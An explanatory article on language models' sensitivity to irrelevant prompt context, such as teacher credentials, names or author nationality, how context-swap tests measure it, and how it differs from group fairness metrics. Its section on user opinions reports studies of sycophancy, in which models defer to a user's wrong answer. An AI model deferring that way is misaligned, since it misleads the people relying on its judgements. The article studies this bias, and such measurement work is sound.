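# Sensitivity to Irrelevant Prompt Context as a Form of Bias in Language Models, and How It Differs from Group Fairness

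## What makes prompt context spurious, and why is being swayed by it called a bias?

Large language models learn from very large collections of text and produce new text in response to a prompt, the text a user gives them. People increasingly use them to make judgements, such as screening job applications or rating a teacher's lesson. These judgements should rest on the application or the lesson itself, but they often shift with other things in the prompt. Many researchers call this sensitivity a bias. It differs from the bias that most fairness tests look for, which shows up as unequal results between groups of people.

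A school might give a model the transcript of a mathematics lesson and ask it to rate, from 1 to 7, how well the teacher managed the class. The prompt also mentions that the teacher has a graduate degree and a National Board Certification, a prestigious credential for American teachers. Those credentials do not change what happened in the lesson. Nam and Demszky (2026), in *Mitigating LLM biases toward spurious social contexts using direct preference optimization*, compared this description with one that credits the teacher only with a certificate in elementary mathematics. The more prestigious credentials raised the ratings from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite by an average of 0.18 points, a small effect. A stronger contrast, between a teacher who trained at a named university before starting work and one who started with no formal training, changed the same ratings by 1.21 points.

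### How context gets into the answer

Nam and Demszky split the prompt into parts, and their notation is handy. X is the text under judgement, here the transcript. Q is the question about it, here the request for a rating together with the scoring rubric. C is the added context, here the sentence about credentials. The model M turns all of this into an answer Ŷ:

Ŷ = M(X, C, Q)

A careful human rater might read the transcript, set the credentials aside and score the lesson. A language model receives the whole prompt, background included, as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). It calculates from the entire sequence how probable each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The tokens of C therefore enter the calculation that produces a "4" or a "5", alongside those of X. Training can make a model give C almost no weight when Q does not call for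 it, but nothing in the procedure guarantees this. People also often want C to affect the answer, as when someone asks for a dinner recipe and mentions a nut allergy.

Many models also write out reasoning, called chain-of-thought, before they answer. This reasoning becomes part of the sequence, so C can influence the answer by first influencing the reasoning.

There is some evidence of how one type of context, a user's stated opinion, travels through a model. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that the opinion enters the model's internal representation of the last prompt token early and then skews the retrieval of the answer. A small set of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, carries the opinion. When those heads were disabled, the models deferred to the user much less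 and lost little factual accuracy.

### Spurious for which question?

Nam and Demszky treat the teacher's credentials as spurious because the rating concerns one particular lesson, and the transcript of that lesson is the same whatever the teacher's qualifications. This differs from the statistical sense of the word, in which a correlation is spurious if it has no causal link and arises by chance or because a third thing drives both variables. The credentials don't fit that definition, since training may well make people better teachers, as Nam and Demszky grant.

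So the definition has to refer to the task. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) informally defines a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something in the input "that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter". In the notation above, C is spurious for a given X and Q if changing C doesn't change the right answer to Q about X. The same C may not be spurious for a different Q. Credentials should not affect the answer to "how well did this teacher manage this class?", but they are good evidence for "which of these applicants should we hire for September?". Veitch and colleagues make the same point with film reviews. Whether a model should use a film's genre to help guess a reviewer's star rating depends on what the analyst wants the guess for.

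Someone therefore has to decide what matters, and researchers decide in different ways. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, went through 287 papers and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. More often the papers judged a correlation by what it did in practice. In 126 of them the concern was whether the correlation would hold on new data, and in 104 whether it was relevant to the task. Another 80 worried about social or ethical harm, and 53 asked whether a human would use the same cue. (Many papers used more than one test.)

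These tests can disagree about a single fact. If certified teachers do teach better on the whole, a model that relies on certification will keep some predictive power in new schools, so the correlation passes the test of holding on new data. It may also pass the human-likeness test, since people are influenced by a source's standing too. It fails the relevance test because the rubric is about conduct in the lesson, and it arguably fails the harm test because ratings affect careers. Work on prompt context relies mostly on the relevance test. That is fairly safe for a rating tied to a written rubric, but it is much harder to say what is irrelevant to open-ended advice, because the asker's circumstances may bear on the answer.

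### Kinds of spurious context

The most obvious kind of spurious context is a fact about the author of a text or the person it describes, such as the teacher's credentials. A name can have the same effect. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) change "James Smith" to "Jamal Washington" and leave the rest of an application alone, or credit the same evidence first to a Harvard study and then to one from a community college. In one of their investment cases, a model moves from "buy" to "hold" when the analysis is credited to a retail investor's blog instead of a top analyst at JP Morgan, even though the company's figures stay the same.

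An author's stated nationality can change how a model rates an argument. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models rated how far they agreed with 4,800 statements under various claims about who had written them. One statement argued for recognising Taiwan as an independent state. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, gave it 85% agreement when the prompt credited it to "a person" and 0% when the prompt credited it to "a person from China". In its written reasoning, the model assumed that a Chinese author ought to support the One-China Principle. That assumption about the author has nothing to do with the merits of the argument. This example is extreme, but across all the statements, the Chinese attribution still lowered the model's agreement by about 6 points compared with naming no author.

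Context can also concern the person asking. Nam and Demszky wrote the prompt as if it came either from the teacher in the transcript, asking about their own teaching, or from a coach reviewing someone else's. The rating should not depend on who asks for it.

The asker may also volunteer an opinion, such as "As a coach, I would give this lesson a 7." The usual concern is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the person asking at the expense of accuracy. The term implies that the model is seeking approval, which may be misleading. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models factual questions along with a user's wrong answer. They told the models in some prompts that the user would see the reply, and in others that only a private grader would. The wrong answer skewed the replies by a similar amount either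 way. It also swayed the models when the prompt attributed it to someone else, and did so far more often when that source looked credible. This evidence suggests that an opinion works much like other context, in that the model gives it more weight than it deserves. Unlike a diploma, though, an opinion is at least about the question, so it may deserve a little weight.

The last kind is framing and formatting, which add no facts. "95% of patients survived" and "5% of patients died" describe the same operation, and Basu and Chakraborty test whether a model's decision stays the same when one wording replaces the other. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reviews earlier audits and lists slight changes, such as to the order, wording or labels of the answer options, that can alter a model's scores on moral, cultural and political tests. Strictly speaking, a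 rewording changes X or Q and leaves C empty, but researchers group it with the other kinds because the meaning, and therefore the right answer, stays the same.

Even nonsense in a prompt can sway some models. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) reports that including either a random string of characters or the false sum "2 * 3 + 4/2 = 111" significantly shifted the preferences about wealth that Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, showed in its moral choices. These shifts are hard to interpret as prejudice about anyone, so not every shift should be read as a sign of prejudice.

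### Three meanings of "bias"

The word "bias" is used in at least three senses, and whether sensitivity to irrelevant prompt context counts as bias depends on which one is meant.

The descriptive meaning of "bias" claims the least. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a systematic shift in decisions caused by the presence or absence of some attribute, and explicitly distinguishes this from unfairness or discrimination. In one example, two loan applications had identical financial details and differed in one sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. Its chain-of-thought did not mention religion in either case, but treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and as tolerable in the other. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage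 points more often. This difference is a bias in the descriptive sense, and would be one if it ran the other way.

The same method flagged Spanish fluency in hiring decisions. An employer has good reason to consider it when staffing a bilingual help desk, but probably not when hiring a welder. Arcuschin and colleagues leave judging whether a factor is inappropriate to a later audit of the particular task.

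A shift in one setting also does not show that the model has a fixed leaning in every setting. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) reports that in 19–52% of the pairs of prompt templates it compared, the answers could not be explained by a single underlying bias that the context shifted up or down.

In its normative, everyday sense, bias means unfair treatment, typically of a social group. Even this sense is used loosely. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many never specified the harm or who was harmed. The survey lists three findings that were all called "racial bias": word representations placed names associated with African Americans closer to unpleasant words, sentiment scores changed with the names in a sentence, and toxicity detectors rated tweets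 in African-American English as more offensive. These are different behaviours, and they may hurt different people in different ways. The papers' measurements also often failed to match their stated concerns. Thirty cited the unfair allocation of resources such as jobs or credit as a motivation, but only four proposed a technique that addressed it.

The survey by Blodgett and colleagues covered only social bias and excluded papers that used "bias" in other senses. It would not have included work on a model that favours well-credentialled teachers of every race and sex.

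The third meaning is stereotyped association. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, adopt it in a footnote, following social psychology. Their test gives a model a list of words and asks it to attach one of two names to each, for instance Julia or Ben. The score is

bias = (share of Julia's words that are about weddings) + (share of Ben's words that are about the office) − 1

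The score is 1 if Julia gets only wedding words and Ben only office words, and 0 if each gets an even mix. In one such task, GPT-4 attached "white" to all eight pleasant words and "black" to all eight unpleasant ones. Yet on the ambiguous questions in an established benchmark, where the right response is to decline to guess, the same model declined 98% of the time.

A model's associations need not carry over into its decisions. Bai and colleagues measured decisions separately and found weaker bias there. Basu and Chakraborty point out that a model might link "nurse" with "female" and still make even-handed hiring recommendations, while another might pass a stereotype test but change its recommendation with the applicant's name. For spurious context, the change in the decision is what matters, so the right starting point is the descriptive meaning of "bias", which leaves open whether the change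 is wrong.

### When a shift does harm

In *AI biases as asymmetries*, Waters and Honenberger (2025) follow the philosopher Thomas Kelly in defining a bias as the violation of a symmetry that the context leads one to expect. They hold that many such violations are harmless, but that a bias becomes unacceptable when it makes the system less accurate, allocates something unfairly, or departs from a sound way of reaching the answer.

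A rating swayed by the teacher's credentials can fail on all of these counts, even when race and sex play no part. If the same transcript earns a 4 with one sentence about the teacher's credentials and a 5 with another, at least one of the ratings is wrong. The model has also used information that the rubric leaves out. And two teachers who gave equally good lessons get different ratings, for a reason neither could defend to the other.

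It is debatable how serious a wrong that is. Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that arbitrary decisions by an algorithm are a moral concern only in special circumstances, in particular when many institutions use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built on the same data, because the same person may then be arbitrarily excluded by many of them. Language models come close to this case, since a small number of them serve a great many employers and schools. If one school's model marks a teacher down for lacking a certificate, other schools that use it will probably do the same.

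A tester can find such a shift with one transcript and two versions of the prompt, by keeping X and Q fixed, changing C, and comparing the answers. This procedure, called a context swap here, requires no record of anyone's race or sex. Group fairness metrics leave every file unchanged, sort the people in the files by a characteristic such as race or sex, and compare how often each group gets a good result or suffers an error. A model that marks down every uncertified teacher may still give men and women the same average rating, and a model that ignores certificates may give them different averages.

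## How is a model's sensitivity to spurious context measured?

Suppose a bank uses a language model to approve or reject 200 loan applications, and each prompt includes a note from the branch. A tester can check whether small talk in the notes affects the model's decisions by running a context swap, which adds "The applicant enjoys golf" to every note in one run and "The applicant enjoys darts" to every note in another.

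The applications used in the swap have to include some that could go either way. If every applicant is bankrupt, the model will reject them all in both runs, and the notes will seem to have no effect even if they would change its decision in a closer case. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested 18 models on answering questions such as "Did the agent greet the customer?" from a transcript, a task that call centres now automate. They balanced their data so that "yes" and "no" were the right answer equally often.

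The two versions of the context should differ in one fact and match in length, tone and position, since any of these can also change the output. If the swap alters the text being judged, the tester also needs to check that its meaning hasn't changed. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues changed agents' names, inserted phrases such as "Inshallah", or put background information above the transcript. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to compare each altered transcript with the original, and it rejected 20% of the ethnicity and religion versions because their meaning had changed. Human reviewers agreed with at least 98% of those it accepted. But Claude Sonnet 4 was also one of the 18 models under test, and it was the least sensitive. The filtering may have given it a slight advantage by removing pairs that it judged to differ in meaning.

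The tester keeps everything else fixed, including the instructions, the model version and the settings, and starts a new conversation for each prompt so that the two versions never appear together. Finally, the tester pairs the two answers for each application, measures how far they differ, and checks whether chance could explain the difference.

### From résumés to prompts

Social scientists developed this design to test employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in reply to more than 1,300 job ads in Boston and Chicago. They randomly gave half the résumés very White-sounding names, such as Emily Walsh, and the other half very African-American-sounding names, such as Jamal Jones. Applicants with White-sounding names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and the others about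 15. Because the assignment was random, the names must have caused the gap. In earlier studies, pairs of actors went to job interviews, but two people never match exactly, and the actors knew the study's purpose.

The method works only if readers infer from a name what the researcher intends it to convey. Bertrand and Mullainathan used Massachusetts birth certificates to find names that were much more common in one racial group than the other, then asked 30 people in Chicago about each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not perceive them as African-American, even though they were distinctively African-American in the records.

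Résumé audits compare average callback rates because an employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice. The audits therefore can't show whether a particular employer would have treated a particular applicant differently. A tester can make this comparison with a language model by submitting every version of the same text to it.

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, measured this sensitivity in classifiers that estimate how likely an online comment is to be toxic. Their baseline classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. They replaced each identity term in a comment with others from a list and averaged the absolute change in the score. For short, harmless forum comments, the average change was 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier has what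 they call "counterfactual token fairness" if its score stays within a small margin when one identity term replaces another. The word "token" is apt because the swap changes a word in the text, not anyone's identity.

Garg and colleagues borrowed their training methods from research on robustness, which tests whether a model's output stays the same after small changes to its input. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 language models, all long since superseded, for both robustness and fairness. The robustness tests added typos and changed capitalization. The fairness tests also altered the input, but by replacing terms associated with a gender or race, or by turning Standard American English into African-American English.

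For both kinds of test they reported worst-case accuracy, which gives a model credit for a question only if it answers every version correctly. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right in each of two versions, but misses a different 20 each time, scores 60%. A low score therefore may have nothing to do with identity. One model fell from 72.6% to 38.9% on questions about stories under the robustness changes alone. Worst-case accuracy also requires a known right answer, which a loan decision or a lesson rating may not have.

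By 2024, swap tests were a standard tool. In *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained*, Doan, Chu and colleagues (2024) list them among four ways of evaluating large prompted models. They note that outsiders usually can't inspect the internals of such models and have to judge them by their outputs. Context swaps require only those outputs, so outsiders can run them.

### Four measures of the change

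Let Ŷᵢ(a) be the model's answer about case i under version a of the context, and Ŷᵢ(b) its answer under version b. The symbol Σ means a sum over all n cases.

The signed mean shift is the average answer under one version minus the average under the other:

signed mean shift = (1/n) Σ [Ŷᵢ(a) − Ŷᵢ(b)]

For yes-or-no decisions, an approval counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, so the shift is the change in the approval rate. The 0.18 points that Nam and Demszky report for prestigious credentials is a shift of this kind. The shift shows which version the model scores higher and by how much. If the versions name two groups of people, it can under some conditions equal the gap in approval rates between them. Its weakness is that opposite changes cancel. If a context raises half the ratings by a point and lowers the other half by a point, the shift is zero.

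The flip rate is the share of cases in which the decision changes, in either direction:

flip rate = (1/n) Σ 1[Ŷᵢ(a) ≠ Ŷᵢ(b)]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they agree. Changes in opposite directions don't cancel out, but the flip rate doesn't show which direction each change went. It also misses any change in score that doesn't change the decision. If the bank approves every application that scores above 50, a fall from 95 to 51 counts as no change.

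The mean absolute score difference covers that case by averaging the size of the change and ignoring its sign:

mean absolute score difference = (1/n) Σ |Ŷᵢ(a) − Ŷᵢ(b)|

Garg and colleagues' gap of 0.14 is an average of this type. For yes-or-no decisions, such an average equals the flip rate. Like the flip rate, it doesn't show the direction of the change, and random variation always increases it. If a model is equally likely to give a 4 or a 5 to every lesson, two runs of an identical prompt will differ by half a point on average.

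Jensen–Shannon divergence compares whole distributions of answers. Let P(y) be the probability of answer y under version a, Q(y) its probability under version b, and R(y) the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σ P(y) log₂[P(y)/R(y)] + ½ Σ Q(y) log₂[Q(y)/R(y)]

where the sums run over all possible answers. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they share no answer. Suppose a model always rates a lesson 4 under one version, and under the other rates it 1 half the time and 7 half the time. The average is 4 in both, so the signed mean shift is zero, but the divergence is 1.

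The formula does not account for the distance between answers, however. If one version always produces a 4 and the other produces a 4 or a 5 equally often, the divergence is 0.31, and it stays 0.31 if the 5 becomes a 7. Estimates from a handful of samples also come out too high, because two small samples from the same distribution rarely match exactly. The tester should calculate the divergence separately for each case and then average, because opposite changes can cancel if the answers to all cases are pooled, as they do in the signed mean shift.

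None of the four measures shows whether the answers are correct. A model that approves everybody scores zero on all of them, the best possible result. One of Garg and colleagues' altered classifiers could no longer tell identity terms apart, so it rated "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" as equally likely to be toxic, at 61%, which is far too high for both. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues therefore reported accuracy separately. GPT-4o mini and a version of GPT-5 mini had nearly the same accuracy (79% and 81%), but their flip rates were 10.9% and 6.3%.

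### Two swaps on 200 applications

In the bank example, the model approves 100 of the 200 applications when the note mentions darts. When the note mentions golf, it approves 30 that it had rejected and rejects 10 that it had approved, which makes 120 approvals. The tester then swaps "The applicant has a dog" with "The applicant has a cat". The model approves 100 applications under each version, but 20 applicants get a loan only with the dog sentence and 20 others only with the cat sentence.

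| | Golf instead of darts | Dog instead of cat |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections that become approvals | 30 | 20 |
| Approvals that become rejections | 10 | 20 |
| Signed mean shift | +10 points | 0 |
| Flip rate | 20% | 20% |
| McNemar's statistic | 10 | 0 |

McNemar's test, in the last row, asks whether the changes lean in one direction more than chance would explain. It sets aside the 160 applications whose decision stayed the same, since they favour neither version. If golf makes no systematic difference, each of the 40 changed decisions was as likely to go up as down, like the toss of a coin. With u decisions raised and d lowered, the statistic is

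(u − d)² / (u + d)

For the golf swap this is (30 − 10)² / 40 = 10. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 10 or more less than 0.2% of the time, so the model almost certainly favours golfers. (When only a few decisions change, the tester should calculate the exact coin-toss probability instead.)

The pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the same 200 applications, each appearing twice, were treated as 400 different people, comparing 120 approvals out of 200 with 100 out of 200 would give a statistic of only about 4, just past the 5% significance threshold.

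McNemar's statistic is zero for the pet swap, which is consistent with either an effect of pets or pure noise, because the test only detects whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other. Perhaps the model favours dog owners who have a house and cat owners who rent, in which case 40 people got a different decision because of their pet. But the pets may also have had no effect. Suppose the model approved each of 80 borderline applications half the time. Two runs would then disagree on about 40, roughly 20 in each direction, even if the prompts were identical. The tester can separate these explanations by running each version many times. If the differences are noise, the model will approve a given borderline application about half the time with either pet, whereas a model that responds to pets will approve it much more often with one of them.

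Running each of 200 applications 20 times still gives a sample of only 200 applications, so the tester should average the runs for each application before testing for significance. A tester who tries many contexts also needs a stricter threshold, since about one in 20 contexts that have no effect will appear significant at the 5% level by chance.

### Choices that change the result

A context can state a fact outright, as in "The applicant is working class", or only hint at it, as a mention of darts might. An explicit label makes clear what the tester changed, but it may understate the problem if developers have trained the model to be careful with obvious demographic labels. Hints are closer to what real documents contain, but they also carry other meanings. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names over membership of a minority organisation because they felt that a membership would convey more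 than race. But names also differ in how common they are. Dwivedi-Yu, Dwivedi and Schick (2024) point out in *FAIRPAIR* that a model may assign a higher probability to a sentence about "Tom" than to one about "Julius" simply because "Tom" appeared more often in its training data.

The choice of cue can change the result. When Mayilvaghanan and colleagues signalled a call-centre agent's ethnicity through the name alone, an average of 6.0% of decisions flipped across the models. When they also had the agent use a word or two such as "Gracias", 9.7% flipped. They conclude that implicit biases persist, which is plausible, but the second version also changed more of the transcript. Rewording can flip decisions by itself, so a fair comparison would need a paraphrase as a control.

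*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether natural differences in how students write affect the grades that models give them. It uses no names or labels. This is closer to what happens in schools, but it makes the cue part of the work being graded, and a teacher might reasonably count style in an essay, though not in a maths answer.

A tester must also decide what to compare a context with. The golf swap compares two contexts, so its 10-point difference could mean that golf helps, that darts hurts, or both. Both hobbies could even help, with golf adding 15 points and darts 5. Testing a third version with no hobby would show which. Germani and Spitale used statements with no named author as this kind of baseline. But leaving out the context also shortens the prompt, and the model may react more to the missing sentence than to the missing fact. A bland sentence of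 similar length is a safer baseline.

With more than two versions, an average over all pairs can hide a strong effect. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues used six ethnicities, which make 15 pairs. If a model treated five of them identically and decided 30% of cases differently for the sixth, the five pairs that include the sixth would each have a flip rate of 30%, the other ten would have no flips, and the average would be 10%.

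Finally, running each prompt only once can mislead, because a model may change its decision even when the prompt stays the same. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues also measured how often this happened by running the original prompts repeatedly. Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1 had similar flip rates under the swaps, 10.6% and 10.9%. But Haiku never changed its decision when the prompt stayed the same, while DeepSeek-R1 did so 9.0% of the time. Nearly all of DeepSeek-R1's flips might therefore be noise, whereas Haiku's were a response to the changed prompts.

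A tester can remove most of this noise by having the model always pick the most probable next token, but this shows only one of the answers that users may get. Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues warn that a model whose likeliest answer is harmless can pass such a test even if its next likeliest answers are terrible. They had six older models continue sentences such as "John is a man working as a counselor", and the same sentences about Jane, 100 times each. Their score compares the two sets of continuations with the variation inside each set:

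F = B² / (V₁ × V₂)

B is the average difference between a John continuation and a Jane continuation, and V₁ and V₂ are the average differences among continuations of the same prompt. An F near 1 means that John and Jane continuations differ no more than two continuations of the same prompt do. The larger models had lower B than the smaller models, so they would have looked less biased by B alone, but their F was higher because their continuations also varied less.

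Free text is also hard to score because the scorer may itself be biased. Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues changed "white man" to "black man" in an insulting sentence, and a standard toxicity classifier rated the second version as 43% more likely to be an insult. They therefore rewrite every continuation about John to be about Jane before comparing the two sets, so that both sets have the same name and pronouns.

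## How does this differ from demographic parity and other group fairness metrics?

A group fairness metric, unlike a context swap, compares a model's answers about different people, such as the men and women who apply to a bank for loans. Researchers developed these metrics for ordinary statistical classifiers, but the metrics work equally well for a language model because calculating them requires only the model's decisions.

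### Demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration

Let A be an applicant's group, 1 or 2. Let Y be the true label, which is 1 if the applicant would repay the loan (a "qualified" applicant) and 0 otherwise. Let Ŷ be the model's decision, which is 1 for an approval. P(… | …) is the probability of what comes before the bar among the people described after it.

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires equal approval rates:

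P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2)

If the bank approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other, the parity gap is 20 percentage points. The impact ratio, which divides the lower rate by the higher, is 0.67.

Y doesn't appear in this formula, so demographic parity doesn't measure whether decisions are correct. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to it. First, a bank can achieve parity by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the approval rates match. This can happen without ill will if the bank has little data on one of the groups. Second, if a larger share of one group would repay, parity rules out the perfect model, which approves exactly the people who would repay.

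Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds instead, which compares only people with the same true label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equalized odds requires qualified applicants to have the same chance of approval whichever group they belong to, and the same holds for unqualified applicants. A model that predicts perfectly always meets this condition. Hardt and colleagues also define a looser version, equal opportunity, which applies only to qualified applicants.

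Calibration starts from the prediction and compares what happened afterwards. If the model gives each applicant a score S, calibration requires

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 2), for every score s

If 70% of the men who score 0.7 repay their loans, then 70% of the women who score 0.7 should too. Otherwise a loan officer has a reason to treat a man and a woman differently even when they have the same score. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses a stricter version, in which the share who repay must also equal the score. For yes-or-no decisions, *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) requires that the same share of approved applicants be qualified in each group.

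### Why the group metrics conflict

These definitions became the subject of a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. As Kleinberg and colleagues recount, critics found that it wrongly rated African-American defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Others replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both findings can be true, and Kleinberg and colleagues proved that some such conflict is nearly unavoidable.

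Their argument is short. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who are qualified. Let m₀ be the average score of its unqualified members and m₁ the average score of its qualified members. The equivalent of equalized odds for scores is that m₀ and m₁ are the same in both groups. If the scores are also calibrated in the strict sense, a group's average score must equal its base rate:

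(1 − p) m₀ + p m₁ = p

which rearranges to

m₀ / (1 − m₁) = p / (1 − p)

The left side is the same for both groups, but if the base rates are 60% and 40%, the right side is 1.5 for one group and 0.67 for the other. The original equation can then hold for both groups only if m₀ = 0 and m₁ = 1, so every unqualified person scores 0 and every qualified person scores 1. A score can therefore satisfy both conditions only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Even a score that almost satisfies both conditions must come close to one of these two cases.

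*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) shows the same conflict for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose two groups have 300 applicants each, and 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 are qualified. The model satisfies equalized odds because it approves 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified applicants in both groups. In group 1, it approves 144 qualified and 24 unqualified people, so 86% of those approved are qualified. In group 2, it approves 96 qualified and 36 unqualified people, so only 73% are. With these base rates, a model that approves some qualified applicants in each group can equalize both this percentage and the error rates only if it never approves an unqualified applicant.

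*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) sums up the conflict between calibration and equal error rates as "you can't have it all", and demographic parity conflicts with both when base rates differ. Calibrated scores average 0.6 in one group and 0.4 in the other, which violates parity for scores. Equal error rates produce unequal approval rates unless the model is as likely to approve unqualified people as qualified ones. Even perfect prediction fails parity here, so no useful model can satisfy all three metrics when base rates differ.

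Context sensitivity is not part of this conflict, because a model can ignore an irrelevant note whatever the base rates are. A bank can therefore get a flip rate of zero without giving up any of the group metrics.

### Individual fairness

The standard fairness notion closest to a context swap compares individuals. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that a model should treat similar people similarly, and wrote this as

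D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

Here x and x′ are two people, and d(x, x′) is how different they are for the purpose of the task, from 0 to 1. M(x) is the set of probabilities the model gives to each possible outcome for x, and D is the distance between two such sets. For a loan, D is the difference between two people's chances of approval. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances can differ by at most 10 percentage points. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition, and it has the same form as a robustness requirement.

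The difficulty is choosing d. Someone would have to decide, for instance, whether a nurse with a small debt is closer to a builder with none or to a nurse with a large one. Dwork and colleagues expect d to come from outside the company that makes the decisions, perhaps from a regulator or a civil rights organisation, and they want it to be public and open to revision. They acknowledge that justifying the assumption that such a measure is available is one of the most challenging parts of their framework.

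A context swap avoids most of this. The two prompts contain the same application and differ only in something irrelevant, so the distance between them is zero and the chance of approval should not change. The tester has to defend only the claim that the context is irrelevant. But the swap covers only pairs that the tester can create by editing a prompt, so it can't show whether the model treats two different but equally creditworthy people alike. The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) describes a version of individual fairness that comes closer to a swap, by comparing a person with the person they would have been with a different protected attribute.

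Individual fairness does not guarantee demographic parity. Dwork and colleagues showed that the largest parity gap it allows depends on how different the groups are. Suppose the distance d between two people is 0 if both are qualified or both are unqualified, and 1 otherwise. Turning a group that is 40% qualified into one that is 60% qualified means moving a fifth of its members a distance of 1, for an average of 0.2. This average is the "earthmover distance" between the groups, and it equals the largest parity gap an individually fair model can have, which here is 20 percentage points.

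If a society wants parity between such groups anyway, Dwork and colleagues suggest keeping the rule within each group but relaxing it between groups. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) studies a similar relaxation, under which a model may treat two people with identical records differently if they belong to different groups. A model could therefore satisfy the relaxed rule and still change its decision when a tester swaps the group label.

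### Three models, compared on every metric

Three imaginary lending models show how the tests come apart. Each handles 300 applicants from each group.

Model A approves every qualified applicant and nobody else. In its pool, 180 people in group 1 are qualified (60%) and 120 in group 2 (40%).

Model B has the same pool and also approves every qualified person, but it sets a lower bar for group 2. A third of the unqualified people in either group could clear this lower bar, so the model approves 60 of the 180 unqualified people in group 2.

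Model C is given a different pool, in which half of each group is qualified. Half of the files contain a note from the branch, such as "A pleasure to deal with", and these files are spread evenly over qualified and unqualified applicants in both groups. The model approves all the qualified applicants, but it also approves a fifth of the unqualified ones because of the note.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
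|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, group 1 / group 2 | 60% / 40% | 60% / 60% | 55% / 55% |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Qualified people approved | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Unqualified people approved | 0% / 0% | 0% / 33% | 10% / 10% |
| Approved people who are qualified | 100% / 100% | 100% / 67% | 91% / 91% |
| Demographic parity | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Equalized odds | Holds | Fails | Holds |
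| Calibration | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Flip rate when the group label changes | 0% / 0% | 13.3% / 20% | 0% / 0% |
| Flip rate when the note is added or removed | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 10% / 10% |

Model A makes no mistakes, but it fails demographic parity by 20 points. Hardt and colleagues argue that such a model "can hardly be considered discriminatory", because its decisions match the real outcomes. Swapping labels or notes would not change any of its decisions.

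Model B achieves parity by using the group label. If the bank relabelled everyone in group 1 as group 2, 40 of them would gain a loan. If it relabelled everyone in group 2 as group 1, 60 of them would lose theirs. The overall approval rate would be 50% if all 600 applicants were labelled group 1 and 66.7% if all were labelled group 2. The label therefore has a signed mean shift of 16.7 points even though the parity gap is zero. Model B does violate equalized odds, since an unqualified applicant has a one-in-three chance of approval in group 2 and none in group 1.

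Model C passes every group metric in the table. Yet 15 people in each group would lose their loans if the note were removed, and another 15 in each group would get loans if it were added to the other files, so the note decides the outcome for 60 of the 600 applicants. The group metrics don't detect this because the notes, and the mistakes they cause, are equally common in both groups.

### What each kind of test can detect

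Group metrics average over people, so they can hide who within a group benefits. Dwork and colleagues describe firms that interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but take less care to invite the strongest ones. They also note that parity for a whole group doesn't imply parity for its subsets. For example, a bank could approve equal shares of men and women while favouring young men over old men and old women over young women. Flip rates don't cancel in this way because they count every changed decision, whichever direction it changes.

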